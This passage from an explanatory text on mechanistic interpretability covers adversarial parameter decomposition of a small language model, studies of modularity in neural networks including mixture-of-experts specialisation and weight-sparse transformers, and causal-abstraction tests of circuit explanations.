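*m*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ + (1 − *g*ᵢ)*r*ᵢ,

where *r*ᵢ can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 0.2, for example, can have any mask from 0.2 to 1. Ideally, the output would stay the same for every possible choice of *r*. Nobody can test them all, so the method uses random values as well as an adversarial search, which follows gradients to find the masks that damage the output most.

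Training minimises a weighted sum of five loss terms. In the table, *N* is the original network, *N*ᵣ is the network with masked pieces, *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions, and *s*ᵢ is the total of *g*ᵢᵖ over all tokens in a batch of texts.

| Loss term | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Maximum over *r* of *D*(*N*, *N*ᵣ) | 0.5 |
| Random reconstruction | Average over random *r* of *D*(*N*, *N*ᵣ) | 0.5 |
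| Importance | Average over tokens of Σᵢ *g*ᵢᵖ | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Average over tokens of Σᵢ *g*ᵢᵖ log₂(1 + *s*ᵢ) | 0.0001 |
| Leftover | Average squared entry of *W* − Σᵢ *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ | 10,000,000 |

The importance term pushes every *g*ᵢ towards zero, and the two reconstruction terms counteract this whenever it damages the output. The exponent *p* falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the importance term closer to a count of the needed pieces. The method treats whatever the pieces fail to reproduce as one more component with an importance of 0. The sum is therefore always exact, but the network must also work without this leftover.

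The frequency term breaks up pieces that do two unrelated jobs. The researchers had noticed pieces that did one job when *v*ᵢ · *x* was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative, much like the two poles of a gated neuron. Suppose such a piece is needed on eight tokens, four for each job. Splitting it into two pieces, one per job, leaves the importance term unchanged but lowers the frequency term, summed over the tokens, from 8 log₂ 9 (about 25.4) to 8 log₂ 5 (about 18.6).

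An adversarial search with no limits would be too strict. Interference from inactive mechanisms mostly cancels, but the search could keep the pieces with positive interference and remove the rest, the same kind of worst case that weakened the compact proofs. When evaluating a decomposition, the researchers therefore make the search use the same values of *r* for every text in a batch. This favours faults that affect many texts over chance effects in a single text.

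### What each version fixed

Braun and colleagues published the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. For each input, the method used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered, kept a preset number of components, and trained their sum to reproduce the network's output. A penalty on the rank of each component's matrices kept the components simple. In Elhage and colleagues' toy model of superposition, the method found one component for each feature.

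It also found 100 components, one for each function, in the 50-neuron network that Bhagat and colleagues later re-examined. They raised doubts about what that network computes, so this test is less reliable because researchers no longer know what the correct decomposition should be.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) listed three faults in the earlier method. Every component took as much memory as the whole network. The method worked only for a narrow range of settings, and researchers had to guess in advance how many components an input needs. It also relied on gradients, which are often poor estimates of what happens when a part is removed. The new method introduced rank-one pieces, learned importance values and random masks. It succeeded on all the earlier toy networks and on two harder ones that the earlier method could hardly handle.

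Random masks rarely produce the most damaging combinations. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition of a language model with random masks alone, an adversarial search could still find masks that made the model's predictions worse than random guesses. Adversarial parameter decomposition, the version from May 2026, therefore includes this search in training. It also adds the frequency term and an explicit method for grouping pieces.

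### Results on a four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on a language model with 67 million weights, four layers and six attention heads per layer. They left out the weights that convert tokens to vectors and back, and decomposed the other 28 million. About 10,000 of the initial 38,912 pieces remained in use, and processing a token required 205 of them on average.

The original model's loss is 2.71. With all the pieces and no leftover, the loss is 2.72, so the pieces add up almost exactly to the weights. Using only the pieces that the method marks as needed, those with non-zero importance, gives a noticeably weaker model. Its loss is 2.94, which the original model had reached after 12% of its training.

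The requirement that every combination should work is also only partly met. The divergence from the original predictions is 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320 steps, when the predictions have almost nothing in common with the original ones. The researchers do not want complete robustness, for the reason given above, but they think a much higher level is possible and have not settled how much is enough.

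The researchers compared the methods by replacing all four MLP layers with either transcoders or the pieces that parameter decomposition identified as needed. With the transcoders' usual training, parameter decomposition raised the loss less for the same number of active parts, under all three ways of counting parts. But that training teaches transcoders to match the activations at each layer, whereas parameter decomposition is trained on the final output. When the researchers trained the transcoders on the final output too, parameter decomposition no longer had a general advantage. The table shows how much each replacement raised the loss after this change. In one test, every layer received the original model's activations, and in the other it received activations that already contained the errors of earlier replacements.

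| Replacement for the MLP layers | Original activations | Activations with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | As little as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | As little as 0.32 |
| Parameter decomposition | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The best transcoders do better under the conditions they were trained in and far worse under the others. They seem to learn to compensate for one another's errors rather than imitate each layer. This supports the complaint about functions of a different form, at least for transcoders trained on the final output.

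Parameter decomposition also seems to avoid feature splitting. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, between 6,500 and 7,000 stayed in use each time. By contrast, the number of active transcoder features grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

The number of pieces is stable, but the pieces themselves vary between runs. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starts and matched each piece to the most similar one in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the directions that pieces read and 0.48 for those they write, compared with 0.81 for transcoders trained in the usual way, one layer at a time. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions rather than a single correct one.

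### Attention spread over several heads

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, and circuit research usually treats each head as one part. A piece of a query or key matrix covers all the heads in its layer, so it can represent a computation that several heads share. If *i* runs over the query pieces and *j* over the key pieces, a head's attention score splits into

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ (*v*ᵢ · *a*)(*u*ᵢ · *u*ⱼ)(*v*ⱼ · *s*),

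where *a* and *s* are the stream vectors at the two positions, and *u*ᵢ and *u*ⱼ stand for the parts that belong to this head. The formula leaves out an adjustment for the distance between the positions. In the model's second layer, 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces are in use, so 720 pairs per head cover every text.

One pair of query and key pieces makes the model attend to recent tokens, especially the previous one. The model needs the query piece on 96.7% of tokens and the key piece on 99.8%. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that normally attends to them. Removing any other query piece made no visible difference. One head attends to the previous token more than any other, so a researcher who studied heads separately might mistakenly give it all the credit.

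Another query piece responds strongly to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". This piece usually affects the output only when "it" or "there" came earlier, as in "there is" but not "she is". That is because a query affects attention only when it matches a key, and the matching key pieces respond to words such as "it", "there" and "here". So a piece can be highly active without affecting the output. These pieces also sometimes link a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

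### Why a small graph can mislead

To follow a computation through all the layers, Bushnaq and colleagues drew attribution graphs with pieces as nodes. The influence of a source piece *s* on a target piece *t* is

influence = (∂*a*ₜ/∂*a*ₛ) × *a*ₛ × *g*ₛ,

where *a*ₛ and *a*ₜ measure how strongly each piece responds to its input. The researchers block gradients through all other pieces, so the formula counts only direct effects.

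After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers searched for the pieces needed for this one prediction, with and without adversarial masks. The table shows the probability of "her" when they tested the resulting graphs.

| Graph | Only the graph's pieces | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 pieces, found with adversarial masks | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
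| 6 pieces, found without them | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |

The six pieces form two routes. One carries the information that a princess is female to the position of "lost", and the other recognises the verb and makes a pronoun more likely. This explanation is short and readable, but the six pieces predict "her" more confidently than the whole model does. They leave out the parts of the model that favour other words or limit its confidence. The larger graph includes many more of these parts but is still incomplete, and the researchers did not try to understand all of it.

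The small graphs can still lead to correct predictions about the model's behavior. The corresponding six pieces for "The prince lost" respond to both male and female contexts, which suggests that the model predicts "his" unless something indicates a woman. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only those six pieces, the model predicted "his", as expected.

A second example supports the use of adversarial masks. After "< u , v", the model predicts a closing bracket with a probability of 0.547. When the researchers removed a group of attention pieces from the full model, the probability fell to 0.015. Removing the same pieces from the graph left the probability at about 1 without adversarial masks, but lowered it to 0.021 with them, close to the full model's result. The drawback is that this graph has 158 pieces, for a prediction that a person could explain in one sentence.

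### Rewriting emoticons by hand

If pieces really carry out particular jobs, editing one should change one behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a piece in the third layer's MLP output matrix that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to colons elsewhere. They left its reading direction *v* alone and replaced its writing direction *u* with the direction *o* that raises the score of the letter "o". The new matrix is

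*W*′ = *W* − (*u* + α*o*/‖*o*‖)*v*ᵀ,

where α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is there because *v* · *x* is negative for this piece when an emoticon begins. If *v* · *x* is −2 and α is 3, for example, the piece now adds 6 units in the direction of "o". The edited model tends to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

The researchers compared the manual edit with LoRA, a common way to adjust a model by training a small addition to its weights. LoRA trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit for the same probability of "o". With only ten examples, it had fewer side effects close to emoticons but more across text in general. The manual edit needed no training examples, although the decomposition behind it had used about 13 billion tokens of text. The researchers say they picked this task because the model had several pieces devoted to emoticons. The result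 shows that a targeted edit is possible, but it doesn't establish that most behaviours can be edited this neatly.

### Grouping, cost and larger models

The full method still needs a way to group pieces into components. Bushnaq and colleagues look for the grouping with the lowest

cost = Σⱼ *n*ⱼ(log₂ *k* + α*R*ⱼ),

where *k* is the number of groups, *n*ⱼ is how often group *j* is needed, and *R*ⱼ is how many pieces it contains. In this formula, α sets how heavily the size of a group counts. With 10,000 groups, two equally common pieces merge if one accompanies the other more than about 13% of the time when α is 1, or more than about 60% when α is 10. The researchers did not tune α carefully, so the groups partly reflect an arbitrary choice. The method also looks only at pieces that the model needs at the same token, so it can miss mechanisms that connect different positions, as induction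 heads do. In practice, they mostly interpreted single pieces.

Some pieces are still polysemantic. One piece on the route from "princess" to "her" responds to both women's names and scientific text. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no general measure of how simple a component is and do not know whether their loss terms are the best choice.

The method is also computationally demanding. Judging by the reported dimensions, the network that predicts importance has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Shi and colleagues note in their survey that nobody has tested whether parameter decomposition separates real connections from interference in a network where both are known. They also point out that Olah and colleagues, in their work on interference weights, question whether mechanisms simply add up in the weights. For example, a weight that cancels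 interference between two mechanisms would not belong to either one alone.

The main attempt at larger models so far also contains the most direct criticism. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that weights alone cannot determine which of many possible decompositions a model uses, and that a signal from the final output is too remote to train pieces deep inside a large model. Their method learns features and pieces together, so that feature *i* switches piece *i* on or off. It then trains the pieces to reproduce the output *y* of the matrix they belong to:

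*ŷ* = Σᵢ *g*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ · *x*)*u*ᵢ,  loss = ‖*y* − *ŷ*‖² + error in reconstructing the activations.

They applied both methods to one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen3-8B. To test whether pieces have clear meanings, they gave a language model four examples that activate one piece and one that belongs to another, and asked it to find the odd one out. For Gemma 2 2B, the language model succeeded 62% of the time with pieces from their method and 20% of the time, no better than guessing, with pieces from adversarial parameter decomposition. Adding the local loss to the adversarial method improved its results, but they were still worse than theirs.

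In GPT-2 small, the new method recovered pieces that match parts of the Mary and John circuit. One piece for repeated names and one for induction feed into a third that makes the model less likely to predict "John". Wang and colleagues had described the same arrangement for whole attention heads.

Cao and colleagues reached this scale partly by dropping two of the four requirements. They did not require the pieces to add up to the original weights, or the output to stay the same whichever combination of unneeded pieces is removed. They tested loss terms for both requirements, with mixed or negative effects. The results show that local training can find readable pieces in larger models, but nobody has yet decomposed a whole model of that size under all four requirements.

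### Between weights and parts

Parameter decomposition has features of both weight-level and intermediate-level accounts. Its pieces and the leftover add up to the original weights, so together they omit nothing. Each piece is also an intermediate part that can have a role, such as detecting emoticons. Cao and colleagues show a further overlap between the two kinds of account by proving that a transcoder is mathematically a special case of parameter decomposition, with each feature's encoder and output directions forming a rank-one piece.

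Splitting the weights into pieces gives a much shorter description of how the model handles a single token, but hardly a shorter one of the whole model. Each piece takes between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers to describe, so the 10,000 pieces in use take between 15 and 38 million, compared with 28 million weights. A single token needs only 205 pieces, which take less than 3% as many numbers as there are weights.

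Even a complete set of readable pieces would leave part of the computation unexplained. In an MLP layer, one piece writes to many neurons, each neuron applies its non-linear function to everything it receives, and other pieces read the results. An attribution graph reduces these interactions to one number for each pair of pieces, which holds for only one prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that nobody could calculate the model's output from such a graph without running the model. Their early tests suggest that pieces interact at the neurons more simply than they might have, but the researchers have not yet worked out rules for these interactions.

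## Whether trained networks contain modules

A network's internal interactions would be much easier to describe if most of them took place inside small groups of parts. Researchers could then study one group at a time and treat the rest of the network as a source of inputs. A network has structural modularity if its parts form groups that are strongly connected internally and weakly connected to each other. It has functional modularity if each group does one job and the network uses the same group wherever that job comes up.

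A network can have structural modularity without reusing its parts. For example, a network made of two unconnected copies of the exclusive-or network has two separate modules, but it has learned the same function twice.

### Groups in the weight graph

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, measured structural modularity from the weights alone. They treat a network's inputs, neurons and outputs as points in a graph. The strength of the connection between two points is the absolute value of the weight, and biases are left out. For a division into groups X₁ to Xₖ, the normalised cut is

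n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ),

where W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the connections that leave the group. The volume vol(Xᵢ) adds up the connection strengths of every member, so it counts connections inside the group twice.

Suppose we join the two exclusive-or copies with one connection of strength 1, from neuron A in one copy to the output of the other. The connections inside each copy have a total strength of 7, so each copy has a volume of 2 × 7 + 1 = 15.

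| Division into two groups | Strength between groups | Volumes | N-cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy in each group | 1 | 15 and 15 | 1/15 + 1/15 = 0.13 |
| Inputs in one group, neurons and outputs in the other | 8 | 8 and 22 | 8/8 + 8/22 = 1.36 |

Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's connection strength that leaves the group. The average is about 7% when each copy forms a group, and 68% when we separate the inputs from everything else. Some papers, such as *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), halve the n-cut, so their figures are not directly comparable.

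Filan and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing. They then removed 90% of the weights and used a standard clustering algorithm to look for a division with a low n-cut. Any uneven set of weights will form some clusters by chance, so as a control they shuffled the weights within each layer and ran the algorithm again. The table shows average n-cuts for ten groups.

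| Images and training | Trained network | Shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, no dropout | 7.14 | 7.40 |
| Digits, dropout | 6.69 | 7.42 |
| Clothing, no dropout | 6.98 | 7.26 |
| Clothing, dropout | 6.46 | 7.34 |

Of the 40 trained networks, 39 had a lower n-cut than all 320 of their shuffled versions. The effect is reliable but small. In the trained networks, 65–71% of a group's connection strength leaves the group, compared with 73–74% after shuffling. With only two groups, none of the networks was significantly more modular than its shuffled versions.

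Among other image classifiers, six large networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, were more modular than their shuffled versions, but several smaller convolutional networks were not. The measure uses no data, so it cannot show what any group does.

### Masks that isolate a function

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, object to grouping neurons by their connections, because two functions can pass through the same neurons while using different weights. They looked for functional modules among the weights instead. Their method freezes a trained network and learns a number *l*ᵢ for each weight, which sets the probability of keeping that weight. Training minimises

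error on the chosen function + α Σᵢ *l*ᵢ,

so it removes every weight that the function can do without. The weights that remain are the proposed module. To check whether the network needs them for anything else, the researchers invert the mask, which removes the module and keeps the rest.

One network learned to compute *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, both modulo 100, with separate inputs and outputs for the two sums. Both sums use the same operation, so one adding module could compute both. The table gives the accuracy of a feedforward network on this task. Guessing would be right 1% of the time.

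| Weights kept | *a* + *b* | *c* + *d* |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Those needed for *a* + *b* | 100% | 1% |
| All except those needed for *a* + *b* | 20% | 94% |

The network had learned two copies of addition, much as with exclusive-or. In another experiment, a network used the same inputs and outputs for addition and multiplication, and the two masks overlapped most in the input and output layers. Csordás and colleagues conclude that networks specialise but do not reuse. They suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the same weights would have to both transform the data and route it to the right place.

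They found a similar problem in networks that translate commands such as "jump twice" into a series of actions. They first trained a network on every kind of command, then learned a mask on a set that left out combinations with "jump". The masked network did badly on those combinations, even though the remaining commands illustrated all the same rules. The original network seems to have had separate weights for particular combinations. The same was true of a transformer, even though it reuses each layer's weights at every position.

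These experiments used small networks and narrow tasks. The inverted mask is informative only if two functions use entirely separate weights. Because the search removes whatever its examples do not require, it could also damage a general mechanism that those examples only partly use.

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) reply in *Break It Down* that Csordás and colleagues never searched for the individual steps, such as a general "repeat" operation. Lepori and colleagues trained networks to find the odd one out among four images. In three, one shape was inside another and touching it. A network could store this combination as a single template or check "inside" and "touching" separately.

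Lepori and colleagues learned a mask for each step and tested the resulting subnetwork on images that break only one of the two rules. In many cases, the subnetwork for one step performed that step better than the other, and removing it impaired that step more than the other. They found the same pattern in a small language model that judged whether subjects and verbs agree.

As a control, they repeated the search in networks with random weights. This matters because a search over millions of weights can find a subnetwork that does a task even if training didn't create one. For three of the results, the trained networks did not differ significantly from the random ones. One of these concerned counting shapes, which the network seemed to do more diffusely. The method also finds only steps that researchers think to look for, and it doesn't test whether a network uses the same step in different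 tasks.

### Whether experts specialise

Mixture-of-experts models have structural modules by design, because their router chooses between separate MLPs, called experts. But researchers in 2026 gave conflicting answers about whether each expert does a distinct job.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared experts with ordinary MLP layers in 12 models. For each of 58 concepts, they looked for a single neuron that could detect it, and usually found better detectors among the experts. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion weights for each token, did better than an ordinary model with 7 billion weights. However, they tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, which may have made the task easier.

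Herbst and colleagues also had a language model describe several hundred experts from the texts on which each one added most to the residual stream. Many of the descriptions were narrow, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics. To test 30 of the descriptions, they wrote new sentences in which the described expert should promote a particular word. That expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to the word. On control sentences written for other experts, the router did not choose it in 80% of cases. They did not remove the experts, so they have not shown that the model needs them for these jobs.

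In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They sorted exam questions into nine subject areas, such as law and mathematics, and listed the experts the router weighted most heavily in each. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which chooses 8 of 128 experts per layer, two areas shared an average of more than seven of their top eight experts. They call these shared experts a "standing committee". But by default, they recorded the router's choice only at the last token of each question. This could exaggerate the overlap, because the end of a multiple-choice question probably looks much the same in law as in mathematics.

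Being chosen also differs from having an effect. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of three layers of the same model. A layer's output is the sum of the chosen experts' outputs *u*ⱼ, each multiplied by a routing weight *r*ⱼ. An active feature *i* therefore splits exactly into contributions from the experts:

*f*ᵢ = Σⱼ *r*ⱼ(*e*ᵢ · *u*ⱼ) + *b*ᵢ.

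For example, an expert with a routing weight of 0.25 and *e*ᵢ · *u*ⱼ = 0.8 contributes 0.2. Another with a routing weight of only 0.20 but *e*ᵢ · *u*ⱼ = 10 contributes 2, ten times as much.

In layer 30, the largest routing weight averaged 23%, but the expert that contributed most to a feature supplied 51% of the positive contributions. About 85% of features had just one or two experts that each accounted for at least a fifth of the total. Zhuo and colleagues also had a language model judge how many of an expert's features fitted a theme, with features from the other 127 experts as a control:

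| Theme | Expert's own features | Features from other experts |
|---|---|---|
| Java programming | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| Website front ends | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

Both findings about Qwen3-30B-A3B can be true, since experts that are active in every subject could still drive different features. But expert 72 is labelled "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness", so whole experts can be polysemantic too. The study covers only one model and relies on sparse autoencoders, so it shares their faults. It also includes no ablations, though Zhuo and colleagues propose testing whether removing an expert mainly affects the features it drives.

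Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, attribute specialisation to how the router scores experts. It multiplies a token's vector by a matrix, so tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores. Different vectors can also get similar scores. In the first layer of one model, the word "apple" went to much the same experts in everyday text and in computer code, but in later layers the choices diverged. The researchers conclude that understanding specialisation is at least as hard as understanding how the model arranges its representations. This is a good reason not to treat the router's choices as an explanation in themselves, but it doesn't show that the experts lack distinct jobs.

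### Training for legible structure

Since ordinary training produces only partial modularity, some researchers have changed the training. In 2022, Anthropic researchers replaced the usual non-linear function in MLP layers with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*).

Because the softmax shares add up to one, active neurons weaken one another's outputs. In a layer of four neurons, a value of 4 stays at about 3.8 if the others are 0, but falls to 1 if all four are 4. SoLU therefore favours representations with few active neurons. In a blind comparison of 600 neurons, evaluators quickly found a clear hypothesis for 60% of those in SoLU models and 35% of those in ordinary models.

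SoLU alone made models perform as if they were 30–50% smaller. Adding a rescaling step after it restored the performance, but apparently by preserving some features in small activations that are easy to overlook. The resulting models had more readable neurons, but the features still in superposition may have become harder to find.

Brain-inspired modular training, a method by Liu and colleagues, gives every neuron a position in space. It penalises large weights and long connections, according to *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). It also swaps the positions of neurons when this shortens their connections, without changing the network's function. Neurons that work together tend to end up close to one another, so the groups are visible in a drawing of the network. Filan and colleagues penalised the n-cut more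 directly. In small pruned networks, this lowered the n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51 and test accuracy from 93.4% to 89.6%.

Gradient routing, a method from 2024, lets researchers decide in advance where a capability should develop. During training, a mask *m* determines which weights each example can change:

change in *w* = −η × *m*(example, *w*) × ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where η is the step size and *L* is the loss. If *m* is 1 for a chosen group of weights and 0 for all others whenever the text is about chemistry, then only that group learns from those texts. Researchers can later remove the group and test whether the knowledge has gone. The method relies on correct labels for the examples, and other weights may still learn related facts from texts that nobody labelled as chemistry. Because people choose the modules, success says little about whether ordinary training would form them.

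### Transformers with almost no connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) took a different approach, which does not require anyone to choose the modules. They trained models on Python code, and after every training step they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept shrank during training, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which made it harder to spread a concept over many neurons.

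The models were tested on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, a pruning algorithm searches for the smallest circuit that still performs the task well. It learns an on-off switch for every neuron, attention channel, and read or write connection to the residual stream. Any part that is switched off is held at its average activation over the training data. The switches are trained to minimise both the task loss and the size of the circuit. The target loss is usually 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

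As a control, the researchers pruned an ordinary dense model that had the same loss on general Python code. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Removing a circuit from the sparse model severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

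Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and chooses two if the average is above a threshold. In a simplified example, a nested list with two open brackets averages 0.2 after 10 tokens but only 0.05 after 40, the same as a flat list after 20. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

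The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both in training and in use. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but the model less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. In more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several parts that also had other functions.

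A follow-up from July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights. It found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models could be interpreted individually, far more than in the dense models used as a control. Because nearly all the weights in a network trained to be sparse are zero and many of the rest have an identifiable role, a weight-by-weight description of it can be partly readable, though it would still be very long.

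### Whether sparse models explain ordinary ones

The models people use are dense, and a sparse model with the same outputs may compute them differently. Gao and colleagues accept that weight-sparse models are unlikely to match the most capable models. They hope that both kinds contain similar circuits, so that researchers would know what to look for in a dense model. The shared mistake on long lists supports this for one task. Both kinds also tend to predict the same tokens poorly, but this is weaker evidence because some tokens are hard for any model to predict.

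The researchers also tried training a sparse model linked to an existing dense one by a "bridge" before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which translates them back. The sparse model and bridges are trained to make these translations accurate and to preserve the dense model's predictions when a computation starts in one model and crosses to the other.

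To test the link, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single mark, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, which became much more likely to output a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, which linked another sparse model to the same dense model and looked at whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model had only four layers, and the researchers picked the signals by hand. The results show that the linked models share some representations, but not that they compute them in the same way.

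Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model to match a large dense one only on a narrow set of texts, such as those involving deception, because this would take much less computation. Mixture-of-experts models may also avoid the objection, since people already use them. Herbst and colleagues found cleaner neurons in models that use a smaller share of their experts per token, though the models they compared also differed in other ways, including their training data. Engineers are moving toward such models to save computation.

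### Where one circuit ends and another begins

Finding a circuit and dividing a network into modules are different tasks. *Subsets and quotients in interpretability*, an online essay, compares them to taking subsets and quotients in mathematics. A circuit is a subset of the network, chosen because it explains one behaviour. A division into modules assigns every part of the network to a group and describes how the groups interact. A collection of circuits doesn't automatically give a list of modules, because circuits can overlap. According to the July 2026 study, one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

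Even in very sparse models, circuits are connected to the rest of the network. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses nine. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could have found the quotation-mark circuit just by following its connections, without knowing the task, but they think this would be difficult for the bracket circuit.

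Where researchers draw the boundary also depends on the cut-off they choose. A lower target loss gives a larger circuit, and Zhuo and colleagues' count of the experts behind each feature depends on their threshold of one fifth. In the graph of two exclusive-or copies joined by a connection of strength *c*, the n-cut is 2*c*/(14 + *c*). This is 0.13 when *c* is 1, 0.67 when *c* is 7, and 1 when *c* is 14, which is about what a random division into two equal groups would give. Because the n-cut rises smoothly, there is no value of *c* at which the copies suddenly stop being modules.

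A module boundary is better supported if it stays in much the same place when researchers change the cut-off, the examples or the search method. Researchers face the same problem of where to draw boundaries when they use parameter decomposition to group pieces of the weights into components.

There may also be no clear boundaries to find. The online post *internal interfaces are a high priority interpretability* argues that machine-learning models, like all software, must consist of specialised modules. One reader, who had spent five years reading the source code of the database system MySQL, doubted this and pointed to a function of more than 1,500 lines. MySQL works despite such code, and its programmers at least had to be able to read what they wrote, whereas ordinary training does not require a network to be readable.

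## Testing whether a circuit explanation is true

Faithfulness, completeness and minimality mainly test whether a circuit gives the right outputs, so a circuit can pass these tests even if its description is wrong about the steps in between. In the causal abstraction framework, researchers test those steps by comparing the network with a simpler algorithm and checking whether a change inside one has the same effect as the matching change inside the other.

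### Swapping values in the algorithm and the network

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe a procedure that comes down to four steps:

1. State the algorithm as a set of variables, with a rule for computing each one.
2. Map each variable to a part of the network, such as a neuron or a group of neurons.
3. Pick two inputs, a base and a source. Run the algorithm on the base, but give one variable the value it has on the source. Run the network on the base too, but give the matching part its activation from the source.
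4. Compare the two outputs, then repeat with other pairs of inputs.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then the third. With 1, 2, 3 as the base input and 4, 5, 6 as the source, replacing the base's intermediate sum with the source's makes the algorithm output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the network also outputs 12 after the same swap in the part thought to hold that sum, the result is consistent with the hypothesis. An output of 6 would mean that this part has no effect, and 15 would suggest that it already contains the third number.

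Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which the two outputs agree. For a variable *V*, a matching part *P* and a set of inputs *X*,

IIA = (1/|*X*|²) Σ_b Σ_s [algorithm(*b*, *V* from *s*) = network(*b*, *P* from *s*)],

where *b* is the base, *s* is the source, and the bracket counts as 1 if the outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. Large models have too many pairs to check, so researchers use a sample.

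The exclusive-or network has only four possible inputs and therefore 16 ordered pairs of inputs. Its output is A − 2B, where neuron A counts how many of the two input bits are on and neuron B detects whether both are on. The table shows tests of three hypotheses, all of which keep neuron B as the detector for "both".

| Algorithm | Variable swapped | Where it is | Agreements | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
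| Count − 2 × both | Count | A | 16 of 16 | 1 |
| At least one − both | At least one | A | 10 of 16 | 0.625 |
| At least one − both | At least one | A − B | 16 of 16 | 1 |

The second hypothesis fails, for example, when the base is 0, 1 and the source is 1, 1. The algorithm still outputs 1, because at least one input is on in both cases, but neuron A goes from 1 to 2 and the network outputs 2. The third hypothesis uses the same algorithm and passes, because A − B has the right value, so two different algorithms get a perfect score on the same nine numbers.

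Geiger and colleagues applied the method to BERT, an early language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. BERT was right 88% of the time, and its activations partly matched an algorithm that compares the two sentences phrase by phrase. A weaker model, with 46% accuracy, showed no such match.

In larger networks, the right part is often a combination of many neurons. Distributed alignment search, from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), looks for such combinations automatically. It rotates the axes of the activation space, swaps some of the rotated coordinates and rotates back. Training adjusts the rotation so that the network's outputs after a swap match the algorithm's as often as possible.

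### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes only swaps that should not affect the network's behavior if the hypothesis is true. For each part, researchers pick another input that gives the same value to the variable the hypothesis assigns to that part, and use the part's activation from that input. They do the same for the parts that feed into it, all the way back to the input. Parts that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant can take their activations from any input. If the network still behaves much as before, the hypothesis passes the test. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that researchers use the hypothesized algorithm only to choose replacement inputs and never change a value inside it.

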